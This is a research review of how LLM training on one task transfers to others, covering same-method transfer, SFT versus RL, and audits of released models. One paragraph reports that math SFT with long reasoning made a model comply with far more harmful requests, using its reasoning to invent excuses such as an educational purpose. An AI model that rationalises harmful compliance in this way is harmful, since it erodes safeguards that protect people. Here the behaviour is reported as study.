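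To see why this helps, suppose that accuracy on a target is the sum of a constant, a term *u* for the quality of the source, a term for the ease of the target, and a term for how well the two match. The ease of the target cancels when two models take the same test. Writing P and C for the topics and I and D for the methods, the source terms contribute the following to the same-method advantage:

| Target | Contribution of source quality |
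| --- | --- |
| PI | *u*(CI) − *u*(PD) |
| PD | *u*(CD) − *u*(PI) |
| CI | *u*(PI) − *u*(CD) |
| CD | *u*(PD) − *u*(CI) |

Each source appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the column adds up to zero. A source that is better for every target by the same amount can't affect the average.

Goudarzi and colleagues ran the experiment with five pretrained models and three seeds, using 450 training problems from each source. The same-method source was better for every model and every target, by an average of 10.8 points, ranging from 8.2 for Gemma-3-4B to 16.2 for Qwen3-4B. They repeated the experiment with number theory and geometry as the topics. The methods were complement counting (count the unwanted cases and subtract) and the pigeonhole principle (with more objects than boxes, some box holds at least two). The average advantage was 14.3 points. The advantage was positive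 for every model with every seed, so random variation between runs can't explain it. In a smaller check with one seed, training all the weights instead of using LoRA gave a similar average advantage for four models, while the fifth failed to train properly.

As the training set grew from 150 to 450 problems, the average gain from the same-method source rose from 9.7 to 13.3 points, while the gain from the same-topic source stayed around 2.

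Qwen3-4B was the only model that could solve many of the problems before training. It averaged about 33% on the four targets of the main experiment, while no other model scored above 4% on any of them. Same-method training raised Qwen's average by 9.9 points, while training on the same topic with a different method lowered it by 6.3. In the second experiment, the changes were +4.0 and −11.7 points, respectively. For Qwen, much of the advantage of same-method training therefore came from avoiding the losses that same-topic training caused.

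The other four models' gains are harder to interpret because a score near zero can mean that a model doesn't give its answer in the expected form. Goudarzi and colleagues warn against reading these scores as a lack of knowledge. Training on either source would presumably fix the form of the answers, so the problem affects the gains over the base model more than the comparison between sources.

All the problems are synthetic. One model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote each problem to fit a given topic and method, then solved it eight more times without being told which method to use. Goudarzi and colleagues kept a problem only if three other models agreed on which method those solutions used. This filter is sensible for an experiment that needs clean categories, but it removes problems with several natural solutions, as many competition problems have. The advantage of a shared method is probably smaller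 in ordinary data, where methods are mixed and harder to label.

Rotation also doesn't remove every other similarity between source and target. Goudarzi and colleagues checked the wording of the problems and found that same-topic sources resemble the target more closely, so similarly worded problems can't explain the result. But the models also train on solutions, and solutions that use the same method and were written by the same model may share whole phrases or even a formula.

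The second experiment gives some reason to suspect this. The same-method advantage averaged about 25 points when the target used the pigeonhole principle and about 4 when it used complement counting. Goudarzi and colleagues caution that results for single targets include differences in source quality, so pigeonhole problems may just be better training data. However, many pigeonhole problems are about finding how many objects guarantee a repeat, and one short formula solves them all. A model that learned the formula from number theory problems could apply it to geometry problems. This would be transfer across topics, but of a formula, which is much narrower than a way of reasoning.

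### Training on MATH and on Omni-MATH

*Projected Distillation* compares training on two competition datasets, MATH and Omni-MATH, a harder set of olympiad problems. The experiment used only problems that Qwen3-8B failed on all 16 attempts, which left 628 from MATH's training data and 2,178 from Omni-MATH. One copy of the model trained on 501 of the MATH problems and another on 501 from Omni-MATH.

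In projected distillation, a stronger model makes the smallest edit that turns a student model's failed attempt into a correct solution. The student then trains to prefer the edited passages to its original ones and to imitate its own correct solutions. The stronger model redoes the corrections as the student changes.

Both copies were tested on the same hard problems, which neither had trained on. The last column combines problems from three other competition collections. All figures are percentages.

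| Trained on | MATH, average accuracy | MATH, solved at least once in 16 attempts | Omni-MATH, average accuracy | Omni-MATH, solved at least once | Other collections, average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1.3 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| MATH | 5.6 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 12.8 | 2.4 |
| Omni-MATH | 4.5 | 36.2 | 2.2 | 14.6 | 3.0 |

Training on Omni-MATH produced 74% of the gain in average accuracy on MATH that training on MATH itself did. Training on MATH produced 69% of the gain on Omni-MATH that training on Omni-MATH did. All of these gains were very small, however, and after training on MATH, the model still failed more than 98% of its attempts at the Omni-MATH problems.

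Each source had only one training run. Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test, which makes all the gains look somewhat larger than they are, but this affects both copies, so it shouldn't greatly distort the comparison between them. The experiment is evidence of transfer between competition datasets of different difficulty, perhaps because the two require many of the same methods. It can't show whether the model learned those methods or became more reliable at using ones it already knew, since it had solved 15% of the hard MATH problems at least once before any training.

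### Learning arithmetic before word problems

Source and target can also share a single component skill. GSM8K problems all require arithmetic, which small models used to be bad at. *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (Gangwar, Bhat and Kani, 2025) gives an example in which Dylan buys 38 chicken sausages and 6 more fish sausages than chicken sausages. A model with fewer than a billion parameters set up the solution correctly but calculated 6 + 38 = 42 and then 38 + 42 = 74, when the correct total is 82.

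Gangwar and colleagues used a program to generate about 1.3 million arithmetic problems, including fractions and percentages. They finetuned small models on these problems and then on GSM8K, and compared them with models finetuned only on GSM8K. They used two versions of the GSM8K training data, one with the original solutions (about 7,000) and one with about 175,000 correct solutions generated by Mistral 7B. The table shows accuracy without and with the arithmetic stage. MultiArith is a set of simpler word problems that none of the models trained on.

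| Model | GSM8K, original solutions | GSM8K, generated solutions | MultiArith, generated solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlanT5-Base | 7.7 → 10.5 | 17.5 → 21.4 | 31.1 → 42.2 |
| FlanT5-Large | 12.9 → 17.1 | 22.4 → 27.7 | 45.0 → 73.3 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 → 6.6 | 14.8 → 19.6 | 44.4 → 70.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7.9 → 7.4 | 21.4 → 25.9 | 55.0 → 72.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 8.5 → 7.1 | 19.9 → 24.3 | 52.8 → 75.0 |

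With the larger training set, the arithmetic stage raised every model's score, by 4 to 5 points on GSM8K and 11 to 28 points on MultiArith. The larger gains on MultiArith make sense if its problems mostly require calculation, while GSM8K problems also require other skills.

To check that better calculation was responsible, Gangwar and colleagues gave each model a correct GSM8K solution ending just before the result of a calculation and asked it for the result. The arithmetic stage raised accuracy on this task by an average of 11.7%. It also helped the GPT-2 models trained on the original solutions, even though the two larger ones scored slightly lower on GSM8K itself. Gangwar and colleagues think arithmetic training made those two models harder to adapt with so few word problems. The losses are also small enough that they could be due to chance.

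This is better evidence about the mechanism than the Mistral agents' gain on GSM8K from arithmetic training, because it measures calculation separately from the rest of the solution. But these models are very weak by current standards. A model that already solves more than 90% of GSM8K has no trouble adding 38 and 6, so the same training would probably do little for it.

### From competition problems to word problems

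*Projected Distillation* directly tests transfer from MATH to GSM8K. It trains six copies of Qwen3-8B on hard MATH problems, each with a different method, including GRPO and two versions of projected distillation, and evaluates them on the full GSM8K test set. Before this training, the model scored 93.4% on GSM8K, and none of the six copies exceeded that. GRPO came closest at 93.2%, and the worst method scored 88.2%. The copy that did best on MATH-500 gained 4.0 points there but lost 1.9 on GSM8K. Its MATH-500 result was partly luck, since two more runs of the same method scored lower on that test.

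The base models were very different, which may explain why these results seem inconsistent with the Mistral agents' gain of 3.3 points. Before training, the Mistral agents answered about half of the GSM8K problems correctly when debating, and they trained on their own solutions to fairly easy MATH problems. Qwen3-8B had less than 7 points left to gain and trained on problems it almost never solved. To improve, it would need to become more careful on simple problems, and there is no obvious reason why practice on the hardest ones would help with that. Kordi and colleagues found that transfer fades with distance, which would also predict little or no gain here.

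Differences in difficulty alone don't explain why GSM8K was such a good source for MATH in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, but shared methods might. The advantage of GSM8K training was almost entirely in algebra, and many MATH algebra problems, like most GSM8K problems, require turning a description into quantities and working through the calculations in order. But the experiment by Goudarzi and colleagues gives no reason to expect GSM8K to do better than MATH's own algebra problems, which share both topic and method with the target. Differences in training settings and rewards are a more likely reason that it did.

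The arithmetic experiments are also hard to explain by shared methods alone. Practising sums helped small models solve word problems, even though a bare sum has no story and no plan to work out. Transfer may depend on what the model currently gets wrong. Arithmetic practice would then help a model that chooses the right steps but miscalculates, while one that calculates well but chooses the wrong steps would need examples of the method.

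One could test whether shared methods matter by training copies of one model on equal numbers of MATH algebra and MATH geometry problems, matched for how often the base model solves them, and testing both copies on GSM8K. If shared methods matter, the algebra-trained copy should do better. If both improved equally, the gain would more likely come from something any mathematics training provides, such as practice in finishing solutions and stating the answer clearly.

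## Controlled experiments from mathematics to other subjects

If training on mathematics mainly teaches a model to finish its solutions and state its answers clearly, it should help with other subjects too. In July 2025, Huan and colleagues looked for such gains, first by surveying more than 20 released models. Those finetuned with RL usually did better than their base models outside mathematics, while all nine SFT models in the main comparison did worse on tasks that need little reasoning. But the models also differed in their base models and training data, so the researchers then ran a controlled experiment.

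### The same questions, by imitation and by reward

The researchers started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had not been finetuned to follow instructions, and used 47,000 mathematics questions. For SFT, they generated solutions with the larger Qwen3-32B and kept only those with correct answers. Qwen3-32B can produce long reasoning before its answer or answer directly, so they trained one SFT model on each kind of output. They trained a third copy of the base model with GRPO, using only the questions and final answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

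| Test | Base model | SFT with thinking | SFT without thinking | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| **Mathematics, average** | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
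| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (health exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| **Other reasoning, average** | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
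| **Non-reasoning, average** | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

Each average is the mean of the four scores above it. Huan and colleagues report an average of 60.0 for the RL model on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0. This correction reduces its lead over SFT with thinking from 14.7 points to 5.7.

The RL model beat the base model on all 12 tests. It had trained only on mathematics, yet it gained 15.1 points in science and 10.9 in coding. Both SFT models improved in science but got worse at coding, and both lost accuracy on all four non-reasoning tests. The paper reports one run of each method, so small differences, such as RL's 1.8-point lead in science over SFT with thinking, are weak evidence that one method is better.

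Some of the drops in the SFT models' scores look too large to be explained by lost ability. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half of them right, but the SFT models scored 2.3% and 3.3%. They must usually have replied in a form that the scoring program couldn't parse. The researchers also tested Qwen3-14B, the developer's finetuned version of the same base model. It averaged 70% on the four non-reasoning tests with thinking switched off and 29% with it switched on. The weights were the same, so forgetting can't explain the difference.

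Some failures were not scoring problems. One prompt required the model to repeat a request for a resignation email word for word and then write the email. The SFT model went over these instructions for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote the email, while the RL model wrote it immediately.

### How far training moved the model

Huan and colleagues suggest that SFT harms other abilities because it changes the model more. They measured the change in two ways.

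The first concerns hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. For each layer, they reduced the hidden states to the two directions in which they vary most (a method known as principal component analysis) and averaged over the test questions. They then averaged over layers to get one point *z* for each model. The drift is the distance between the points before and after training:

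$$d = \lVert z_{\text{trained}} - z_{\text{base}} \rVert$$

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT with thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT without thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

RL moved the model least in every category. But on non-reasoning tasks, SFT with thinking moved it only slightly further and scored 21.1%, compared with 53.2% for RL. SFT without thinking moved the model three times as far and still scored higher than SFT with thinking. The developer's own Qwen3-14B, with thinking off, had drifted furthest (129.8) and had the best non-reasoning scores. So this kind of drift is a poor predictor of lost accuracy.

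The second measure compares the probabilities that two models, *P* and *Q*, give to each possible next token *t*. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly. Suppose the base model gives two tokens a 50% chance each. If the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37. If it gives them 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.08. These are close to the measured values on MATH-500, which were 0.372 for SFT without thinking and 0.084 for RL. On IFEval, which doesn't test mathematics, the values were 0.283 and 0.019.

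The researchers also had the trained models write answers and checked how the base model would have ranked each token. One problem asks how many treeks weigh as much as one squig, given that ten treeks weigh as much as three squigs and a goolee, and that two treeks and a goolee weigh as much as one squig. Substituting the second equation into the first gives 12 treeks for 4 squigs, so the answer is 3. The RL model's solution had 15 tokens that changed rank, while the SFT model's had 390, many of them words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The SFT model found the answer early, then rechecked it several times before giving it.

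These measurements fit how the two methods work. RL makes some of the model's own solutions more probable, whereas SFT trains it to reproduce text that it might never have written. A model that learned to think at length for good reasons would also change a lot, so the measurements don't show that a large change is harmful.

### The Transferability Index

To compare models, Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index, which divides a model's relative gain outside mathematics by its relative gain in mathematics. For a group of *n* tests,

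$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{after}_i - \text{before}_i}{\text{before}_i}, \qquad \text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{gain outside mathematics}}{\text{gain in mathematics}}$$

where "before" and "after" are the scores on test *i* before and after training. Positive values are supposed to mean that the gains in mathematics carried over. Here is the index for other reasoning, recalculated from the scores:

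| Model | Relative gain, mathematics | Relative gain, other reasoning | Index | Index without ACPBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT with thinking | 157% | 135% | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| SFT without thinking | 18% | 134% | 741.5 | −24.9 |
| RL | 176% | 148% | 83.9 | 15.0 |

The paper's index values of 68.6 for SFT with thinking and 79.6 for RL don't match its own test scores, but its value of 741.5 for SFT without thinking does. By this index, the SFT model without thinking transfers almost nine times as well as the RL model, although it scored lower on three of the four tests.

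The index reaches 741.5 because of two problems. First, it divides by the model's gain in mathematics, which was small, so learning less mathematics raises the index. Second, the rise from 10.7% to 69.3% on ACPBench counts as a relative gain of 548%, which outweighs the results on the other three tests, and without ACPBench the index is negative.

The base model's ACPBench score of 10.7% may be a poor measure of its ability to plan. The test is multiple-choice, so guessing would usually score higher, and the weaker Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 26.8%. All three kinds of training raised the score to between 65% and 70%, as one would expect if the training taught the model to give its answer in a readable form.

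Relative gains also give equal improvements different weights. A rise of three points is a relative gain of 23% on AIME 2024, where the base model scored 13.0%, but only 5% on MATH-500. If the base score is zero, the relative gain is undefined. Two base models in the survey scored zero on AIME, but the paper still reports an index for the models trained from them.

The index can give a worse score to the model that lost less accuracy. On non-reasoning tasks, it is −250.2 for SFT without thinking and −41.2 for SFT with thinking, although the model trained without thinking kept more of its accuracy. For RL, the index is +29.3, mostly because of CoQA, where the base model scored only 10.0%.

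Differences in accuracy are easier to interpret than the researchers' index. With ACPBench excluded, average accuracy on other reasoning tasks rose by 9.5 points with RL and 0.9 points with SFT with thinking, and fell by 0.9 points with SFT without thinking. These figures support the researchers' conclusion about RL better than their index does.

### Does imitation fail to transfer?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks. The results of Huan and colleagues seemed to extend it to ordinary mathematics.

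Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that the earlier experiments didn't test SFT fairly. Chu and colleagues had trained without long worked reasoning, and Huan and colleagues had trained only briefly. Ren and colleagues finetuned the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems, with long solutions from the same teacher, Qwen3-32B. After one pass, they also found large gains in mathematics, small gains in coding and science, and a loss of about 10 points on IFEval. They then continued training to a total of eight passes, or 640 updates. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

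| Test | Base model | 20 updates | 80 updates | 640 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 77.8 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 95.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 61.8 | 40.8 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |

Most scores dropped sharply and then rose above their starting points. At the end of training, the standard deviation between runs was below one point in coding, science and instruction following, so random seeds do not explain these gains.

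The early dip seems to come largely from the model not finishing its responses. On MMLU-Pro, the average response grew from about 900 tokens to 27,300 after 20 updates, against a limit of 32,768, then shrank to 4,100. The model learned to write solutions as long as the teacher's before it learned to finish them. A researcher who stopped training after 20 updates would conclude that SFT had badly damaged the model.

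However, short training probably doesn't fully explain the results of Huan and colleagues. Their SFT models trained for 1.5 passes, or about 140 updates, each on twice as many examples as Ren and colleagues used. After 160 updates, the model trained by Ren and colleagues scored 48.2% in coding and 61.7% on IFEval, while Huan and colleagues' SFT model with thinking had scored 21.9% and 42.3%. The two groups also got different MATH-500 results for the untrained base model, 60.4% and 77.8%, so their test procedures can't have been equivalent. For IFEval, Ren and colleagues removed the thinking before scoring the answer, which could matter a great deal on a test of following exact instructions.

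### What the solutions contain and who learns from them

Ren and colleagues next varied the training data and kept the rest of the procedure fixed. One version kept the questions and final write-ups but left out the thinking. Another paired the same questions with human solutions, which were often short and sometimes skipped steps. A third replaced the mathematics with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can use 3, 5 and 9 to make 24 by calculating 3 × 5 + 9.

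| Training data | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with thinking | 95.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Same write-ups, no thinking | 82.4 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Same questions, human solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with thinking | 91.5 | 43.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

The human solutions lowered every score, including the mathematics score. Kordi and colleagues had the same problem with MATH's own solutions, so poor transfer in an experiment that uses such data may be due to the data rather than to SFT.

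Training on Countdown with thinking led to better results on MATH-500 than training on real mathematics without thinking. Ren and colleagues conclude that training may transfer procedures such as trying an approach, checking it and going back. Training on arithmetic similarly helped the Mistral agents on GSM8K as much as training on MATH did, but the gains here are much larger, and these procedures are a candidate for what the tasks share.

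The comparison with the base model is not quite like for like, though, because on coding problems the base model wrote about 800 tokens per answer and the fully trained model about 12,600. Some of the gain may come from using more tokens, as some of the gain from debate comes from extra attempts. But length alone isn't enough, because the model wrote even longer answers during the dip and did worse.

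The effect also depends on the base model, and not only on its size. With the same mathematics data, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500 and from 9.1% to 7.0% in coding. At the end of training it was still writing nearly 29,000 tokens per coding problem. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates, then repeated the same check dozens of times until it reached its token limit. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger than Qwen3-14B but started with lower scores, gained 8.4 points in coding and lost 4.2 on IFEval.

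Training on mathematics with thinking made the 14-billion-parameter model less safe. It fully complied with 20.0% of 300 harmful requests before training and 53.7% after. Without the thinking, the figure was 23.3%. The trained model often began with a warning, then used its reasoning to find an excuse to comply, such as an educational purpose. This is also a transfer effect, since the training data contained only mathematics, but the accuracy scores don't measure it.

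Finally, Ren and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO on the same questions and for the same number of updates. SFT scored 66.0% on AIME 2024 and 55.1% in coding, while the better GRPO model scored 19.7% and 44.0%. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because they didn't match total computation and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. Their caution is justified, since Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% on AIME 2024 with RL on the same base model, and each group got far better results from the method it was defending than the other group did.

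### How much data, and from which model

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that RL usually gets far more data than SFT. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, RL ran for 140 steps, each with 512 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 1.1 million solutions. The SFT models were trained on about 70,000.

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,400 mathematics questions, with eight attempts at each. This raised its average on five mathematics tests from 42.7% to 50.9%, and its average on 12 general reasoning tests from 33.8% to 43.8%. They then used SFT to train fresh copies on solutions from either the stronger Qwen3-14B or the RL-trained model. The table shows the average on the general tests.

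| Source of the solutions | One correct solution per question | As many solutions as RL used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

The larger sets had about 138,000 solutions, of which about 98,600 ended in wrong answers. Including the wrong solutions helped, and Hou and colleagues suggest that these solutions still contain useful steps.

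It is safer to say that SFT matched RL than to say, as the researchers do, that it generalized better. The best SFT mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, but both scores have a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers also chose that mixture because it scored best, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure variation between training runs. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6% and RL scored 42.5%.

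SFT did so mostly by copying a model that RL had already trained. When it used solutions from Qwen3-14B alone, it was still seven points behind even with the full amount of data. The experiment shows that imitation can pass on what RL produced, but not that it can replace RL. It also suggests that much of RL's advantage comes from training on solutions close to what the model would write anyway.

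A few tests account for most of these differences in the averages. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10%. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per question scored 1.1% on it and 0.8% on a variant, MMLU-Pro+, compared with 45.7% and 31.8% for the model trained with RL. These two tests make up about 70% of the RL model's lead. The untrained model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, but Ren and colleagues measured 34.8% for the same model. As with ACPBench, the averages probably reflect both reasoning and the ability to answer in a readable form.

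Hou and colleagues have another explanation for the benefit of more data. They had a language model label the methods in each solution and found 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods. When they trained a model on solutions that used only the common methods, rare methods appeared in 40 of its correct answers on MMLU-Pro, compared with 108 for a model trained on the full range. This fits Goudarzi and colleagues' finding that transfer depends more on the method than on the topic, although the labels come from a model and the counts are small.

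The two replies differ on repetition. With the number of updates fixed, Ren and colleagues got better results from eight passes through 2,500 examples than from one pass through 20,000 (51.7% versus 45.4% in coding). Hou and colleagues found that repeating a smaller set was worse than training once on a larger one. The difference may depend on how hard the solutions are to imitate. A model may need several passes to learn from a stronger model's long thinking, but it can learn quickly from solutions close to its own.

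Together, the replies refute the claim that SFT can't transfer, at least for base models as capable as Qwen3-14B. They are consistent with the weaker claim that RL is less likely than SFT to damage other abilities. To avoid that damage, SFT needed long training on good solutions, and some models still got worse at following instructions.

### Which subjects gain

Averages over many tests hide large differences between subjects. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on one subject at a time, with 3,000 examples per subject. They then tested every model on all six subjects, which were mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables.

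The model's scores in mathematics, code and science improved after training on other subjects, but its scores in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless it trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues present the results as a heatmap, with colours scaled separately for each test. The colours show which training subject helped most on a test, but a gain of two points on one test can look as strong as a gain of 20 on another.

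Their explanation is that pretraining covers mathematics, code and science heavily, so RL on almost anything can bring out abilities the model already has, but they didn't measure this coverage. The difficulty of the tests may be part of the reason. Even within mathematics and code, training on other subjects helped more on the easier tests than on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, and some of the logic and simulation tests were the hardest of all.

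Harder mathematics problems made worse training data for some other subjects. When Cheng and colleagues filtered out the easier problems, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 21.7% on AIME 2024 but fell from 82.3% to 73.1% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Accuracy on such tasks collapsed partway through training, so the cause may be an unstable run rather than the difficulty of the problems.

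*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest gains from training on one subject and testing on another. Its library generates more than 100 kinds of problems and checks the answers. Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on algorithmic tasks raised its accuracy from 23.8% to 52.9% in algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% in geometry. Training on games raised accuracy in algebra by 21.8 points, but training on algebra raised accuracy in games by only 0.8 points.

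Following a procedure exactly could help with both algorithms and algebra. But the reward also included a bonus for the correct answer format, and a geometry score as low as 0.8% could rise just because the model learned that format. The tests on outside datasets give some reason to suspect this. After training on generated mathematics problems, the same Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH, from 48.5% to 58.2%, but only 0.5 on GSM8K, with a standard error of about 1.2 for each score. The MATH prompts had no worked examples, whereas the GSM8K prompts had eight, which would have shown even the untrained model how to answer. A Llama model of the same size gained 1.1 points on MATH, which could be due to chance.

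Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models with RL on mathematics and found that they improved across mathematics but little in other subjects. Huan and colleagues, however, had found clear gains in coding and science. These results differ, so RL on mathematics doesn't reliably transfer to other subjects either.

To find the share recovered, one needs a target-trained baseline, and Ren and colleagues provide one for SFT. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 coding problems with long solutions and compared it with the model trained on mathematics:

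| Trained on | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 61.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 |
| Code | 60.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 73.5 |

Training on mathematics produced 60% of the coding gain that training on code did. On AIME 2024, training on code produced 89% of the gain that training on mathematics did. These shares are approximate because two different teachers wrote the solutions and AIME 2024 is a very small test. The two models did almost equally well in science, which neither had trained on. The content of the training problems evidently mattered for coding, but most of the improvement in science must have come from something the mathematics and coding solutions had in common.

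## Audits of released models

Ren and colleagues could measure transfer between mathematics and coding directly because they trained the models themselves. An audit tests models that other people have trained and released, so it can cover many more of them. The auditor compares each model with its own base model on a range of benchmarks, then sorts the benchmarks by whether the model's training data covered their subject. Gains that appear only in the covered subjects are evidence against transfer. The survey by Huan and colleagues was an audit of this kind. Because released models differ in data, training method and settings all at once, an audit can show how often gains transfer to other subjects but is much less able to show why.

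### Eighteen models and sixteen benchmarks

Hu and colleagues published an audit of RL-trained models in June 2025. They began with 466 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that had at least ten likes and a description mentioning reasoning or chain of thought. They used a language model to screen the descriptions and confirmed by hand that 31 of the models had been trained with RL. Twelve of these had public training data, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and a base model that could already follow instructions. The researchers added two new models from the Absolute Zero Reasoner project and, in a revised version of the paper, larger versions of four models, for a total of 18.

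Four of the 16 benchmarks test mathematics (GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023) and seven test programming. The other five cover medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. For each model, Hu and colleagues pooled the changes in accuracy inside and outside its training domains, weighting each benchmark by its number of answers.

They tested significance with the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the two models within each benchmark before combining the results. This keeps a difference in difficulty between benchmarks from looking like a difference between models. If the base model has accuracy *b*ₜ on benchmark *t*, the trained model has accuracy *a*ₜ, and each gives *n*ₜ answers, the combined odds ratio is

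$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_t n_t\, a_t(1-b_t)}{\sum_t n_t\, b_t(1-a_t)}$$

An odds ratio above 1 means that training raised the odds of a correct answer. Training on mathematics raised the GSM8K accuracy of DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 74.7% to 82.3%. The odds ratio is (0.823 × 0.253)/(0.747 × 0.177), or about 1.57, on GSM8K and 1.36 over all four mathematics benchmarks.

On average, the 18 models gained 2.87 points inside their training domains and lost 3.19 points outside them. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains from RL carry over between mathematics and code, but not from either to fields such as law and medicine.

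### What the averages depend on

Thirteen of the 18 models did better inside their training domains than outside. If each model were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 10% of the time. The evidence is a little weaker than that figure suggests, because the models are not independent. Five share one base model, so an unlucky score for that base would distort all five comparisons.

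The size of the average gap owes a lot to one model. Here are the pooled changes, in percentage points, for DeepScaleR and the three Absolute Zero models, which trained on coding problems they had generated themselves:

| Model | Trained on | Inside its domain | Outside its domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | Mathematics | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| Absolute Zero 3B | Code | −6.3 | +2.6 |
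| Absolute Zero 7B | Code | +30.1 | −23.3 |
| Absolute Zero 14B | Code | +25.0 | +24.3 |

DeepScaleR improved both in mathematics and in other domains, though about three times as much in mathematics. The 7B Absolute Zero model looks like an extreme case of narrow learning, and Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that RL itself causes the narrowness, since the model used almost no external training data. But the smaller and larger versions don't show the same pattern. Without the 7B model, the average gap between gains inside and outside the training domain falls from 6.1 points to 3.3.

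Outside coding, the 7B model's pooled score fell by 23.3 points, but the simple average of its changes on the nine benchmarks is a gain of 14 points. It gained 68.7 points on GSM8K and 53.3 on TabFact, a test of true-or-false claims about tables. It lost 44.2 points on LegalBench, a collection of legal questions, and a few points on two other benchmarks. The pooled score fell because LegalBench is so large. The published scores and averages imply that LegalBench supplied about three fifths of the answers outside coding, and FinBench, a test of financial problem solving, another quarter.

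The huge gains are also suspect. The 7B base model scored 0.5% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, while the smaller 3B base model scored 67.3%. The 14B base model scored 4.3% on TabFact, where guessing would score about 50%. These base models had only been pretrained, and they evidently often failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. Hu and colleagues tried to prevent this by testing such models with two kinds of prompt and keeping the better score, but it didn't always work.

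If every benchmark counts equally, the averages for the 18 models are about +2.5 points inside the training domains and +0.5 outside. The models still gain more inside the training domains than outside, but the average loss outside disappears. Neither weighting is the correct one. LegalBench alone is the better guide to how a model handles legal questions, but a reader interested in transfer in general has no reason to give it more weight than all the other benchmarks combined.

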